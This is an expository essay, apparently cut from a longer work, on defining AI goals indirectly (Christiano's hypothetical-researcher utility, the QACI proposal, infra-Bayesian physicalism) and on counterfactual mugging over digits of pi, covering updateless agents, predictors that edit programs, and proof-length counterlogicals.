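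Simple accidents could also spoil the result. If the person ran a program that never stops, they would wait forever and U would have no value. T could cut off any program after, say, a million simulated years, but the person may eventually need longer calculations than any fixed limit allows. One commenter proposed giving T an instruction that reveals whether a program will ever stop. No real computer can do this for every program, but T can because it is imaginary. This would make U somewhat harder for the real AI to reason about.

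The definition may not pick out the intended person. Christiano (2011), in *Hazards for formal specifications*, considers definitions that use the simplest program fitting some data about a person. In a universe with simple laws, that program may describe the entire universe rather than just the person. If someone with much more computing power is simulating the experiment, they could also control its results and make the "person" say whatever they wanted.

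*An argument against indirect normativity* reported a related weakness involving threats against the hypothetical calculation, and said that Christiano agreed it was serious. Replies to the post pointed out that any AI that bargains badly can fall victim to threats, whether or not a calculation defines its goal. One commenter added that the simulated researchers could notice the danger as easily as anyone else and refuse to bargain until they understood how to bargain well. That seems right for dangers people can foresee, but it relies on the simulated researchers being careful in the situation where their judgement is hardest to check. Threats also involve another party that acts on what it expects, so a simple guess about U is no longer enough to decide what to do.

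### Asking an ordinary person on an ordinary day

Christiano later reworked his definition so that it depended on people living in the real world under the AI's protection. An AI able to gain power could presumably predict such people, whereas it might be unable to reason about a lone person with an infinite computer. Tamsin Leake of the research group Orthogonal developed a proposal called QACI ("question-answer counterfactual interval"), which also keeps the person closer to everyday life.

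A computer generates a large file of random data, the "question", and shows it to a user. Some time later, the user saves another file, the "answer". The AI's goal is to maximize the utility function that the answer would have contained if the question had been a request for one instead of random data. The user can spread the work over many sessions, because the answer can be a mathematical expression that runs the whole procedure again with the user's notes as the new question. The next hypothetical version of the user starts from those notes, so a long series of short sessions can serve the same purpose as Christiano's endless reflection.

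Leake and Persson wrote this out as mathematics in *formalizing the QACI alignment formal-goal* and believed they had filled in most of the critical details. The hardest part is finding the two files in a complete description of the world and replacing one of them. An earlier version, *a rough sketch of formal aligned AI using QACI*, searches through ways of splitting a world into a piece of data and everything else. These mostly return garbage when applied to other worlds. The hope was that the correct ways would agree often enough to outweigh the noise, but this was far from proven.

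The random file gives the AI a way to locate the user. Once the AI finds the file on a computer, it can look for the person who was sitting in front of it, ask questions, and predict their answers better and better. This partly answers the hash objection, since recognizing a file takes no understanding of people. *Orthogonal's Formal-Goal Alignment theory of change* gives a similar reason for aiming at files rather than something like diamonds, which are hard to define in a way that still holds after new discoveries in physics. The drawback is that the user's values direct the AI, whatever they are.

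Splitting the work into sessions creates its own risk. If each session has a one-in-a-million chance of going wrong, because the user has an accident or leans on the keyboard, a chain of a million sessions has a 63% chance of going wrong at least once. Asking a thousand slightly different versions of the user each time and discarding the garbled answers would help with such accidents, but it would help less against a persuasive bad idea that most of the versions accept. The definition also depends on what would have happened if the file had been different, so the mathematics has to specify what else would have stayed the same. An error in that specification would change the goal itself, and better guessing could not fix it.

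### Goals stated over computations

Christiano and Leake each define a goal by one calculation. In *Infra-Bayesian physicalism*, Kosoy and Appel develop a general language for goals about calculations. Their agent's utility depends on which computations the universe runs and what their results are. A goal of protecting people, for instance, would refer to the computations that constitute their minds, wherever those computations run.

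The theory uses a set of "computational universes" to represent what the agent doesn't know. Each one assigns a result to every computation under consideration, and most are wrong somewhere. A history of the physical universe is compatible with only some of them. If every compatible computational universe gives 63 for 7 × 9, the physical universe has run that calculation. If some give 16 and others 42, nothing physical depends on the answer, so nobody has worked it out or arranged 63 objects in a 7 by 9 grid.

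The agent considers a set of probability assignments rather than a single one, and chooses the act with the best worst-case expectation. A hypothesis in which a calculation is never run must allow every result compatible with the physical history. In a universe where nobody has computed the digit, the steel agent would therefore have to prepare for both parities. If value were proportional to output, it would split its steel evenly to guarantee 50, whereas an agent maximizing expected value would be indifferent. If staples counted double, the steel agent would make about 67 paperclips and 33 staples, which guarantees a value of about 67. The expected-value agent would make only staples. While the digit is unknown, raising the value of staples therefore leads the steel agent to make fewer of them and the expected-value agent to make more.

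This approach also distinguishes guessing at a result from running the full calculation. An agent could use rules of thumb to narrow down how a person would react to something painful, without simulating the person in detail. This matters for a plan like Christiano's, in which the most accurate way to predict the person would be to create them.

In the original version, every hypothesis had to allow for the possibility that all computations were running. An agent that judges acts by their worst case would then have no reason to prevent a computation it considered terrible, because the worst case would include that computation whatever the agent did. *Non-Monotonic Infra-Bayesian Physicalism*, which appeared in 2025 with mathematics by Kosoy, removes this restriction. Its new rule lets an agent infer that some programs are not running. However, under this rule, an agent that starts out considering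 every combination of physics and mathematics possible will confidently conclude that physics and mathematics are unrelated.

The largest gap in the theory is the lack of a proof that such an agent, starting in ignorance, would learn to do nearly as well as one that knew the truth from the start. Without such a proof, a goal about computations has much the same problem as Christiano's U. The definition may be exact, but nothing guarantees that an agent's early guesses about it will be any good.

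*The Plan − 2025 Update* proposes finding a goal among an AI's internal concepts rather than writing it as a formula. Researchers would learn to read those concepts well enough to find a suitable one, then direct the AI's planning at it. The AI would already have a working grasp of the concept, so this would avoid the hash problem. But researchers would have to identify the right concept among a great many, and one that resembles human values in familiar situations might differ from them elsewhere.

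*How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?* questions whether an AI needs a perfect goal. If an AI pursues long-term aims as hard as it can, even a small flaw in those aims may be disastrous, but people don't have to build such systems. An AI that does limited tasks and accepts correction could work from a rough idea of what people want. It would have much less reason to spend half the steel finding out exactly what they would want after a million years of thought.

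## Paying a predictor over a digit already computed

In the first four cases, an agent that has calculated a digit can simply act on the result. This is not obvious in the fifth case, because the agent faces a predictor.

*Counterfactual Mugging and Logical Uncertainty* (Vladimir Nesov, 2009) replaces the coin in counterfactual mugging with a digit of pi. The predictor says it has just found that the 10,000th decimal digit of pi is 8 and, because 8 is even, asks the agent for $100. Paying would have no other effect. The predictor adds that if the digit had been odd, it would have given the agent $10,000, provided the agent would pay the $100 if the digit was even.

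The digit is 8. In a version discussed in 2012, the agent also has time to calculate the digit before it answers, so it need not rely on the predictor's claim. Nesov wanted to show that an agent should not treat the digit differently from a coin flip just because a mathematical truth could not have been otherwise.

### The same payment before and after the calculation

For an agent that has not computed the digit and gives even odds on its parity, paying has an expected value of $4,950 and refusing has $0, just as with an ordinary coin. Once the agent knows that the digit is 8, paying is a certain loss of $100. An updateful agent therefore refuses, while a logically updateless agent pays even though it is equally sure that the digit is 8.

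Paying is the better policy as long as the prior probability of an odd digit is above 1 in 101.

One of Nesov's readers objected that a predictor that already knew the digit could reliably extract money. Nesov replied that the predictor isn't trying to win, and that its decision to run the game doesn't depend on the digit. The problem has to stipulate this, because the predictor could look up a digit of pi in advance and choose an even one, whereas it couldn't choose the result of an ordinary coin tossed after it announced the game. Even so, if the parity is otherwise a fair gamble, paying remains the better policy unless the agent thinks the chance that the predictor deliberately picked an even digit is above about 98%.

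### Writing a successor

The best-known argument for paying comes from *Should logical probabilities be updateless too?*, which treats committing oneself in advance as a problem about writing a program. It goes as follows:

1. An AI has to write a program that will face the predictor over the millionth digit of pi. The AI can't compute this digit, but the program will be able to. Whatever the program wins or loses goes to the AI.
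2. Only one feature of the program affects the money, which is whether it pays when the digit is even.
3. If the AI writes a program that pays, the AI gains $10,000 if the digit is odd and loses $100 if it is even. This is an ordinary bet on a digit of pi.
4. An AI that is willing to bet on digits at even odds will take this bet, so it writes a program that pays.
5. Now suppose that the AI will face the predictor itself, after computing the digit. If it would refuse at that point, it would now prefer to have the paying program in its place.

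An agent that would refuse to pay after computing the digit is therefore not reflectively consistent, because before computing it, the agent would choose to replace its own way of deciding. The 2012 post concluded that to avoid wanting a replacement, an AI would need a permanent "logical prior", a set of weights for mathematical possibilities that it keeps using after it has ruled some of them out.

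Steps 1 to 4 are hard to fault. They use only the kind of probability that Savage's bettor uses, and they apply to an updateful AI as much as to any other. Such an AI would spend up to $4,950 to have its successor pay. It might not need a successor, because it could leave $200 with a friend who will keep the money if the AI later refuses to pay the predictor. If the digit turns out to be even, refusing will cost $200 and paying will cost $100, so the AI will pay without changing how it makes decisions.

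But the AI has to make this arrangement before it knows the digit, and Nesov's agent gets no warning. The argument shows what an agent would have wanted earlier, without settling whether that gives the agent a reason to pay now.

### Paying because 2 + 2 = 4

The parity of the millionth digit of pi may be as obvious as 2 + 2 = 4 to a program that can compute the digit instantly. Should an agent give up $100 because 2 + 2 = 4, to benefit a case in which 2 + 2 = 5? A reader of Nesov's post had already raised this objection in 2009 by replacing the digit with easier numbers: the 10,000th positive integer, then the smallest non-negative integer, then 0. Someone who would pay over the digit but not over 0 needs to explain why the two cases differ.

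Under the successor argument, an agent should pay only if whoever chose its policy would have taken the bet. A programmer who knows that 0 is even would not bet that it is odd, and so has no reason to write a program that pays. A commenter in 2012 similarly pointed out that an agent would not have committed itself to paying over 1 = 1, because it would have worked out the answer in advance. Whether to pay therefore depends on how doubtful the fact was when someone chose the policy, however obvious it is when the predictor asks for the money.

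So nobody who can add has to build an agent that pays over 2 + 2 = 4. But suppose a primitive program that cannot yet add gives even odds to 2 + 2 being odd, and writes a successor. By those odds the successor should pay, and it would if it kept the same prior. A large enough prize can also make paying worthwhile. If the predictor offers $10 billion, a prior probability of 1 in 100 million is enough, and a cautious programmer might think a mistake in simple arithmetic more likely than that.

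### Whose ignorance counts

In the successor argument, a particular program is ignorant at a particular time, but Nesov's problem doesn't specify such a time. The agent may have learned 10,000 digits of pi years ago, or been built with a table of them.

*Notes on logical priors from the MIRI workshop* records a 2013 discussion at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. It contrasts a "stupid" agent, which can't compute the digit and should pay, with a "smart" agent, which finds the digit obvious and should apparently refuse. But a stupid agent would want any smart agent it wrote to pay. The proposed solution is for the smart agent to inherit a prior from its creators, who couldn't do the calculation. This could give the smart agent a reason to pay even if it had always known the digit.

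But if two engineers build a robot together and only one has looked up the 10,000th digit of pi, that engineer would want the robot to refuse to pay over this digit, while the other would want it to pay. Reflective consistency does not determine which of them the robot should follow. Similarly, an agent that computes the digit at 12:30 will pay if it fixed its prior at noon and refuse if it fixed its prior at one o'clock. Either way, it would not want to replace itself afterwards. A commenter in 2012 complained that any choice of time is arbitrary, and suspected that two agents could fail to cooperate because they had fixed their preferences at different times.

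Reflective consistency therefore gives an agent that expects to meet predictors a reason to become one that pays over digits it has not yet computed. But if the agent already knew that the 10,000th digit was 8 when it first considered the matter, it can consistently refuse to pay over that digit and still pay over digits it doesn't know. To argue that it should pay over the 10,000th digit too, one has to argue that it should follow a prior from before that time, which may be someone else's or one that nobody ever held.

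Nesov suggested treating the position of the digit as random. Even an agent that knew every digit of pi would be unsure, before the predictor drew a position, whether the digit there would be even. It would want to be an agent that pays, for the same reason as with an ordinary coin. This makes the problem much less strange, but only by replacing uncertainty about mathematics with uncertainty about a draw. It doesn't apply if the predictor was always going to ask about the 10,000th digit.

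An agent can follow an old prior and still use what it has computed since. The workshop notes call for an agent that pays the predictor but still calculates the digit when someone offers it a straight bet. It can do both by using the old prior to choose a program to run, instead of choosing an act directly. For a straight bet like that of Savage's bettor, the best program under the old prior calculates the digit before answering, as long as this doesn't take too much computation. In Nesov's problem, a program that calculates the digit and refuses if it is even is worth $0 under that prior, and one that pays is worth $4,950, so the agent should pay whatever the calculation shows.

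To estimate what each program would achieve, the workshop's agent gives weight to several sets of axioms. One might be Peano arithmetic plus the claim that the billionth digit of pi is even, and another might add instead that it is odd, although one of the two must contradict itself. The agent then samples random valid proofs from each set and checks what they imply about the program's results. According to the notes, this solves the problem of the stupid and smart agents, given a suitable prior, but whether it is the right theory in general remains open.

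### The case for refusing

An updateful agent can accept the successor argument as it applies before the agent learns the digit. It agrees that committing to pay would have been worthwhile. But it made no commitment, the digit is 8, and paying now cannot lead to the $10,000.

This agent will not be persuaded by hearing that those who pay do better on average, because the average includes the case in which the digit is odd, and the two sides disagree about whether that case should still count. Defenders of paying reply that decision theory is meant to guide future choices, and that both cases count for anyone thinking about the problem now, before meeting the predictor. This is a good reason to commit today to paying, or to build an AI that pays. It is less persuasive to an agent that has never thought about the problem and suddenly faces the predictor. A commenter on the 2012 post drew a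 similar distinction, saying that a permanent logical prior may well be the right answer to "what kind of AI should I write?" but that "what decision theory should I be following?" is a harder question.

An agent can refuse to pay the predictor without going back on a plan. A *naive* chooser plans to pay, but abandons the plan and keeps the money when it sees that the digit is even. A *sophisticated* chooser works backwards from the end, sees that it would refuse once it knew the digit, and therefore never plans to pay. A *resolute* chooser plans to pay and does so. Sophisticated choice is the standard account in philosophy of how to choose over time.

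The reply is that the sophisticated chooser still fails the test of self-replacement. Suppose that before it computes the digit, someone offers to turn it into a resolute chooser for $1,000. It calculates that the change is worth $4,950, so it accepts. Never abandoning a plan is therefore a weaker requirement than reflective consistency.

A sophisticated chooser might answer that buying the change is itself sophisticated choice, because the purchase is an act available at the start and working backwards shows that it is a good one. People who give a friend their car keys before a party do something similar, and we don't usually conclude that they have the wrong theory of choice. Philosophers have not agreed on what it means for a theory of choice to recommend itself, and whether sophisticated choice does so depends on the definition.

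Wanting to replace oneself also can't always be a sign of irrationality. A predictor could fine every agent that reasons updatelessly, whatever the agent would do with its money, and an updateless agent would then want to be something else. A predictor could penalize any other way of deciding too. The desire to replace oneself is a fairer test of irrationality if payoffs depend only on the agent's policy, not on how it chose that policy. An agent that follows the best policy by its prior then never expects to gain by replacing itself, because its replacement would follow a policy with no higher expected value. An updateful agent has no such guarantee. The guarantee is an advantage for a designer choosing what to build, but an agent that has already computed the 8 no longer judges policies by the prior.

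In the 2009 discussion, Nesov thought that an AI acting on human preferences should pay, but was unsure whether people should, and reported having changed position a couple of times. By 2012, Nesov had come to think that a mathematical discovery can change the value of a whole policy, and wrote that the answer to this puzzle "seems to be 'don't pay up'".

Some people defend an agent that is updateless about observations but updateful about its own calculations, so it pays over an ordinary coin and refuses over a digit of pi. Such an agent never has a reason to avoid thinking, and its defenders accept that it will lose money if predictors often use logical coins. But the boundary between observing and calculating is hard to draw. A commenter in 2012 imagined a safe that contains an ordinary fact about the world and whose combination is the answer to a mathematical problem. Someone who doesn't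 know what is in the safe then also doesn't know the mathematics. Or suppose the agent can either compute the digit itself or read it off a printout. It would be odd for it to pay in one case and refuse in the other. Nesov replied to the safe example that a mathematical fact determines what every working calculator will show, whereas a box may be full in one possible world and empty in another. By that distinction, reading the printout counts as calculating, but the agent has to know which of its observations are about mathematics.

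### When the agent that pays also collects

The *counterfactual prisoner's dilemma* changes Nesov's problem so that paying can benefit the agent whichever way the digit falls. The predictor tells the agent the digit and asks for $100 whether it is even or odd. It then gives the agent $10,000 if it expects that the agent would have paid on hearing a digit of the opposite parity. The agent has four possible policies:

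| Policy | Result if the digit is even | Result if the digit is odd |
|---|---|---|
| Always pay | $9,900 | $9,900 |
| Pay only if it is even | −$100 | $10,000 |
| Pay only if it is odd | $10,000 | −$100 |
| Never pay | $0 | $0 |

As in the ordinary Prisoner's Dilemma, refusing saves the agent $100 whatever it would have done in the other case, yet an agent that always pays does better in both cases than one that never pays, so the two policies can be compared without probabilities. An agent that has computed an 8 can no longer object that paying helps only in an impossible case, because an agent that always pays finishes with $9,900 in the actual one.

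This is a problem for the rule that an agent should consider only cases consistent with what it knows. An agent that applies the rule strictly, and treats the prediction as already fixed, refuses and gets nothing. But it does not follow that an agent should pay in Nesov's original problem, where an agent that sees an 8 and pays does end up $100 poorer.

An agent can also have reason to pay in the dilemma without caring about impossible cases, if it believes that it would decide in much the same way whichever digit it heard. Paying is then evidence that it would have paid in the other case too, and hence that it will receive $10,000. If paying makes that more likely by just over one percentage point, it is worth the $100. One suggested fix is to weaken this link between the two decisions by asking for $200 when the digit is odd, since an agent willing to pay $100 might not pay $200. But the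 link would have to be very weak for paying to stop being worthwhile when the digit is 8.

A side bet can guarantee a gain to an agent that pays, even in the original problem. Suppose that before anyone computes the digit, a bookmaker takes bets on its parity at even odds. An agent that will pay the predictor stakes $5,050 on "even". If the digit is even, the agent wins $5,050 and pays the predictor $100. If it is odd, the agent loses $5,050 and receives $10,000. Either way it gains $4,950. An agent that will refuse can't guarantee a gain by betting. Whatever bet the refusing agent makes, an agent that will pay can choose another that leaves it $4,950 better off than the refuser in both cases.

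The side bet shows that the $4,950 is real money to an agent that can trade on its uncertainty. But the side bet, like the $200 deposit, needs a caveat, because an agent that knew the offer was coming could have committed itself instead.

### Cards, marbles and simulations

The conflict arises even when the predictor has only ordinary abilities. Suppose Alice gets a high card if a certain digit of pi is odd and a low card if it is even, and neither she nor Bob can compute the digit. She can choose to show Bob her card. Bob knows how she plays and states his probability p that the card is high. Alice then loses p² dollars.

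Alice loses nothing if she shows a low card. But if she always does this, Bob will be certain that any hidden card is high, and she will lose a dollar whenever it is, or 50 cents on average. If she never shows her card, Bob always says one half and she always loses 25 cents. When she hides a low card, Alice is in the position of Nesov's agent, giving up 25 cents for the sake of a case she knows is not actual. Bob only needs to know her habits, as good poker players often do, and doesn't have to imagine that the digit is different.

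A puzzle by the LessWrong user Psy-Kosh produces a similar conflict using copies of an agent. In one variant, ten copies share a bank account. Nine of them get a green marble if a digit that none of them has computed is even, and only one does if it is odd. Those with green marbles then choose whether to accept a deal that takes $100 from the account if the digit is even and adds $500 if it is odd. The copies all reason alike, and the deal happens only once. Before the marbles are handed out, accepting is worth $200 on average. A copy that gets a green marble becomes 90% sure that the digit is even, so accepting now appears to lose $40 on average.

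If the split becomes more extreme, a green marble almost proves that the digit is even, and the puzzle approaches Nesov's problem. This similarity is a reason to think about policies in both cases, but not a decisive one, because a copy with a green marble still thinks the digit might be odd, while Nesov's agent has checked the digit.

The comparison also suggests a way for an updateful agent to justify paying. Suppose that when the digit is odd, the predictor runs a copy of the agent, makes the copy believe the digit is even, and sees whether it pays. An agent that seems to have computed an 8 might then be the copy. If it gives this a probability of one half and cares about the money the real agent receives, paying is worth $4,950 again. One of Nesov's readers similarly proposed that when the agent's calculation gives a certain parity, the agent should consider that the predictor may have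 altered the agent's code to give that answer.

This lets the agent update on everything it knows and still pay, but the copy has to care about someone else's winnings, and the agent has to doubt a calculation that it may have checked in several ways. Beliefs about which copy one is also can't always replace an updateless policy. *Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?* (2024) considers agents that follow causal decision theory, which judges an act by what it would cause. It proves that in some simple problems, no theory of such beliefs that meets certain conditions would lead these agents to the policy that is best beforehand. Dropping one of the conditions doesn't help much, because any such theory then approves, in some problems, every policy that gives each act a nonzero chance, even though some of those policies are worse than others.

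A predictor that doesn't use a simulation needs another way to work out what the agent would do if an odd digit were even. *A cat-belling problem for FDT* (jessicata, 2026) argues that such questions have no well-defined answer.

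## What the predictor calculates when the digit could not have been different

When the digit in Nesov's problem is even, the predictor only asks for $100. When it is odd, the predictor has to decide whether to hand over $10,000, based on whether the agent would have paid if the digit had been even. With an ordinary coin, the predictor can run the agent's program, tell it that the coin landed tails, and see whether it pays. But an agent that calculates the digit doesn't rely on being told. According to a comment under *Should logical probabilities be updateless too?*, an agent that checks an odd digit will find that it is odd, so it is unclear what it could mean for the agent to have checked and found it even.

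The predictor has to work out what the agent would do if the digit were even, which is a counterlogical because the digit is necessarily odd. In ordinary logic a falsehood implies everything, so "the digit is even" implies both that the agent pays and that it refuses.

The agent needs a counterlogical too. Suppose the game depends on the first digit of 2^65536, which is 2. The predictor asks for $10 because the digit is even, and would have paid $9 for an odd digit if it expected the agent to pay. The leading digits of numbers like this are even only about 39% of the time, so for an agent that doesn't know the digit, agreeing to pay is worth about $1.57. But this assumes that the predictor would have offered the same game if the digit had been odd. The agent can't check that by reading the predictor's program, because it doesn't know what else would be different if the digit were odd.

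The predictor could interpret the offer in at least four ways. It could edit the agent's program where it uses the digit, give the agent a false report of the digit, accept whichever conclusion has the shorter proof from the false premise, or use an estimate it made before anyone could compute the digit. Which agents get the prize can depend on the method.

### Editing the program

Nesov had in mind a predictor that edits the agent's program before running it. The 10,001st decimal digit of pi is 5. Suppose the game is about that digit, and the agent's program pays $100 only if the digit is odd. Since the predictor asks for money only if the digit is even, this agent would never pay when asked. Yet if the predictor runs the program unedited, the program calculates the 5 and pays. So the predictor replaces the result of the calculation with "even" and runs the edited program, which refuses.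 The edit creates no contradiction, because the edited program is a valid program that differs from the original.

Substituting a different digit is easy when a single, clearly marked step calculates it. In the discussion of *Counterfactual Mugging and Logical Uncertainty*, a reader asked what 13 × 3 would be if 3 × 3 were 8. Someone who multiplies digit by digit would get 38. A computer that multiplies in binary never looks up 3 × 3, so it has no such step to change. Nesov replied, "Which 3*3?", and argued that the meaning of the problem determines which parts of a program are about the digit, even if the programmer has disguised them. He accepted that editing something as pervasive as whether 1 is even would be much harder.

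### Giving a false report

The predictor could instead leave the program unchanged and tell it that the digit is even. How a program responds to a given message is an ordinary fact, so this version is as well defined as the coin version.

But an agent that can calculate the digit can exploit the predictor by paying only if the predictor's report is wrong. If the digit is even, the report is correct and the agent keeps its $100. If the digit is odd, the predictor tests a copy of the agent with a false report. The copy notices the error and pays, so the real agent gets $10,000. The real agent never pays, and at even odds this policy is worth $5,000, which is $50 more than always paying.

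This works only if the agent trusts its own arithmetic more than the predictor's word. The predictor could make the method fail by giving the copy no time to check, or by making the copy's calculator show an even digit. But rigging the calculator is a kind of editing, and the predictor would have to find every calculator the copy might use.

### Following the shorter proof

Another comment under the 2012 post suggested comparing the lengths of proofs. Suppose the millionth digit of pi is odd, and the agent's program pays whenever the predictor asks. From the false premise that the digit is even, one can prove in a few lines that the predictor asks and the agent pays. One can also prove from this premise that the agent refuses, but only by calculating the digit and deriving the refusal from the resulting contradiction. The proof that the agent pays is far shorter, so the predictor treats the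 agent as one that pays. The two proofs can't both be short, because together they would make a short proof that the digit is odd, and for a suitable digit no such proof exists.

The agent that pays only when it catches a false report also loses under this rule. A short proof leads from "the digit is even" to "a working calculator will show an even digit", wherever the calculator is. The report therefore looks correct under the false premise, so the agent refuses to pay and the predictor keeps the prize.

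*Notes on logical priors from the MIRI workshop* turns the comparison into probabilities. Each possible conclusion gets a weight that depends on the length of its proof, and its probability is its share of the total weight. Suppose each extra symbol halves the weight. If the proof that the agent pays has 100 symbols and the proof that it refuses has 110, paying gets 1,024 times the weight of refusing, so its probability is 99.9%.

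The rule works only if determining the digit is harder than understanding the agent. If the digit is easy to calculate and the agent's program is long, the shortest proofs may use the contradiction, and an agent that always pays may lose the prize. One commenter asked why such an agent should be penalized, and the reply was that perhaps a mathematical fact should count as a logical coin only if it is harder to prove than simple facts about the agent.

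Scott Garrabrant conjectured that proof length is a guide to counterlogicals in general, so that if "A implies B" has a much shorter proof than "A implies not B", then B would be true if A were. Sam Eisenstat presents an exception in *A Counterexample to an Informal Conjecture on Proof Length and Logical Counterfactuals*. In his example, a program chooses between two acts. Act 1 earns $10 if Peano arithmetic is consistent and nothing if it isn't. Act 2 earns $5. The program chooses act 1 only if it finds a proof in Peano arithmetic that act 1 would earn $10. It finds none, so it chooses act 2.

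Since arithmetic is consistent, it seems that act 1 would have earned $10. But Peano arithmetic proves that if the program chooses act 1, it earns nothing:

1. If the program chooses act 1, it must have found a proof that act 1 earns $10.
2. Peano arithmetic can then prove that the program chooses act 1, and so that it earns $10.
3. Act 1 earns $10 only if Peano arithmetic is consistent, so Peano arithmetic would have proved its own consistency.
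4. By Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, it can do that only if it is inconsistent, in which case act 1 earns nothing.

Peano arithmetic has no proof of the opposite conclusion, so Garrabrant's rule gives the wrong answer. Eisenstat attributes this to an inference in the proof that runs backwards, from the act to what must have caused it. Similarly, even if you would jump from a third-floor window only if there were a net below, that doesn't make jumping safe.

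A revised conjecture in *Proof Length and Logical Counterfactuals Revisited* also failed. *Counterfactual Induction* adapts logical induction to use proof lengths, which at least gives definite answers to questions about impossible worlds. Eisenstat's example shows that a predictor can't rely on proof length alone, but it doesn't show that the rule fails for a distant digit of pi, where the short proof runs forwards from the digit to the request and then to the payment.

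### Why editing can make the problem unfair

Alex Appel, who worked with Kosoy on infra-Bayesian physicalism, argued in 2018 that there is no clean way to edit an agent whose beliefs come from a logical inductor. The inductor's prices reflect the trades of a huge number of programs. Some calculate the digit by well-known methods and others by methods nobody has discovered. Some work on encrypted data, estimate the digit by random sampling, or check themselves for tampering and report an error. A group of programs can also encode digits of pi in the price of an obscure statement, where other programs can read them. To deceive the inductor consistently, the predictor would have to falsify everything connected with the digit, then everything connected with that, and eventually all of mathematics.

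A predictor could edit only the obvious calculations. Appel describes two inductors that both know the digit. Suppose the digit is odd and each inductor pays only if the predictor's report is wrong. In one inductor, most of the influential traders calculate the digit in ways the predictor doesn't recognize, while in the other, most use methods it can find and edit. After making its edits, the predictor tells each inductor that the digit is even. The first still believes the digit is odd, so it pays, but the second now believes the digit is even, so it refuses. In reality, the first wins the prize and the second gets nothing, even though the unedited inductors would act identically in every situation they could actually face.

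Here, a decision problem is fair if an agent's payoff depends only on what it does or would do, not on how it decides. Editing makes the problem unfair because the predictor pays these two inductors differently depending on where they hide their arithmetic. Appel compares this to judging someone by what they would do if they believed the moon was about to crash into the Earth. You probably can't control that version of yourself, so it would be unreasonable to expect you to choose a policy that suits it.

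The proof-length rule can also be unfair, because an agent with a convoluted program may lose a prize that a simpler agent with the same policy would win.

Unfair problems, such as the one where the predictor fines every updateless agent, are poor tests of how well an agent decides. An agent that knew a predictor's editing method could rewrite itself to get the prize, but another predictor's method might reward the opposite change. One of Nesov's readers concluded that if such problems count, no way of deciding is reflectively consistent.

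Appel assumes that the inductors know the digit when they choose their policies. A commenter fairly objected that the puzzle is supposed to be about digits the agent can't work out in advance, and that an inductor can't predict a digit that is too hard for its traders. But this objection doesn't remove the problem with editing, because an agent that calculates the digit later, just before it answers, still has calculations that the predictor must find and change.

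Others have defended editing by imagining a causal diagram of the agent's mind, in which the predictor changes the agent's knowledge of the digit and everything that depends on it. A sceptic asked for a procedure that would produce such a diagram for an arbitrary mind, or even for GPT-2, an early language model. If there are several reasonable procedures, the agent's payoff depends on which one the predictor uses.

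The agent also has to know what the predictor leaves unchanged. In another of Appel's examples, the predictor pays $2 if a bit is 1, provided the agent would pay $1 if the bit were 0. The agent can first look at a clue, which is equally likely to be 0 or 1 and matches the bit 75% of the time. Always paying is worth 50 cents on average. A policy of paying is worth $1.25 on average when the clue is 1 and loses 25 cents when it is 0. Paying only when the clue is 1 is worth 62.5 cents on average, so the agent should look.

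But this is true only if the predictor keeps the clue the same when it imagines the bit being different. If it changes the clue to match, the agent should choose its policy without looking at the clue. Appel concluded that, before choosing a policy, an agent should learn everything the predictor will hold fixed, and that the puzzle is about controlling what the predictor computes. On this view, the agent does not need to care about mathematically impossible worlds.

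### An estimate made before anyone could compute the digit

A reply to Appel gives a version in which the predictor never has to imagine false mathematics. Suppose that today everyone can perform 10^5 steps of computation, which is too few to learn anything about the parity of the digit of pi in place 10^10. Later, everyone will be able to perform 10^100 steps, which is plenty. (Real computers passed this digit long ago, but any digit out of everyone's reach would do.)

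Today, the predictor estimates the probability p that the agent will pay $1 if the digit is odd. Later, everyone computes the digit. If it is even, the predictor pays the agent $10 with probability p. If it is odd, the agent chooses whether to pay the predictor $1.

For an agent that will pay, the expected value today, in dollars, is

½ × 10p − ½ × 1 = 5p − 0.50.

If the predictor foresees that the agent will pay, p is 1 and the policy of paying is worth $4.50. If it foresees that the agent will refuse, p is 0 and refusing is worth nothing. The predictor doesn't have to be perfect. If it gives a paying agent only a 60% chance of paying, the policy is still worth $2.50, compared with $0 for an agent it knows will refuse. The policy of paying is worthwhile if it raises the predictor's estimate by more than ten percentage points.

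The predictor could be a logical inductor, or anyone with a reason to make good estimates, like Bob in the card game. It chooses p before anyone knows whether the digit is odd, so it can treat either answer as possible. It never has to revise its estimate after the digit is known, when it might be conditioning on something with probability zero. It also doesn't run a copy that the agent could recognize. If the predictor asks for the dollar, the digit really is odd, so an agent that pays only when it catches a false report will refuse.

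This version is also much fairer than editing. If the predictor plays with many digits, about half should be odd, and each odd digit lets it see whether the agent pays. Two agents that behave alike will produce the same record, so a predictor that learns from that record has no reason to treat them differently, wherever they do their arithmetic.

The example shows that an agent can face the conflict between its earlier and later probabilities without anyone reasoning about a false digit. Appel's argument is therefore a strong objection to a predictor that edits programs, but not to the whole family of problems. The example also specifies whose ignorance counts, because there is a definite time at which nobody can compute the digit. It doesn't prove that an agent should pay after finding that the digit is odd, because an updateful agent can still refuse for the same reasons as in Nesov's problem.

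### Counterlogicals about one's own choice

Some theories require counterlogicals even when no digit is involved. *Functional decision theory* tells an agent to treat its decision procedure as a mathematical function and to choose the output that would lead to the best outcome. *Cheating Death in Damascus* (Levinstein and Soares, 2020) defends the theory as an improvement on its two main rivals. But a mathematical function has only one output for a given input, so when the agent considers what would happen if the function gave any other output, it is considering something impossible.

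Barnett's *What decision theory provides the best procedure for identifying the best action* shows how this could go wrong. Suppose act *a* is better than act *b*, so the function outputs *a*. The agent then asks what would follow if the function output *b*. Since the function does not output *b*, the agent can prove that *b* would lead to a wonderful outcome, and so conclude that it should choose *b*.

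*Two Attempts to Formalize Counterpossible Reasoning in Deterministic Settings* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2015) examines two ways to make such reasoning precise. One uses a diagram in which a node represents the agent's algorithm. The agent sets the node to each possible act and follows the arrows to see what else changes. In a Prisoner's Dilemma against an exact copy, the same node controls both players, so the agent compares mutual cooperation with mutual defection and cooperates. But nobody knows how to draw such a diagram in general. The agent would have to recognize its own algorithm in another programming language, or handle an opponent that copies it only 80% of the time. It would also need a rule for how changing one mathematical fact affects others, and a predictor needs the same rule to imagine a different digit of pi.

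The other method goes through the possible outcomes from best to worst and, for each one, searches for an act that provably leads to it. This also produces cooperation against a copy. But suppose someone uses it to find the best act for a program that always chooses Low, where High earns 3, Medium 2 and Low 1. If the search considers Medium before High, it recommends Medium instead of High, because the program provably never chooses Medium and a falsehood implies everything, including that choosing Medium earns 3.

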